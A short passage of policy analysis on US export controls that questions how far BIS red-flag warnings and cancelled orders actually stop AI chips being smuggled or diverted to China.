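The totals also don't measure how many chips the red flags kept out of China. Epoch AI's estimate rises from 2024 to 2025, while BIS was publishing its new warnings, but demand for smuggled chips also grew when the US government restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025. Smuggling might have grown faster without the warnings, or at the same rate.

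Cancelling an order doesn't necessarily prevent diversion, because the buyer can go to a less careful seller or, as prosecutors allege happened with Megaspeed, come back under another company's name. To learn how much diversion the red flags prevent, BIS would need sellers to report the orders they refuse, and would then have to find out whether those buyers got chips elsewhere.
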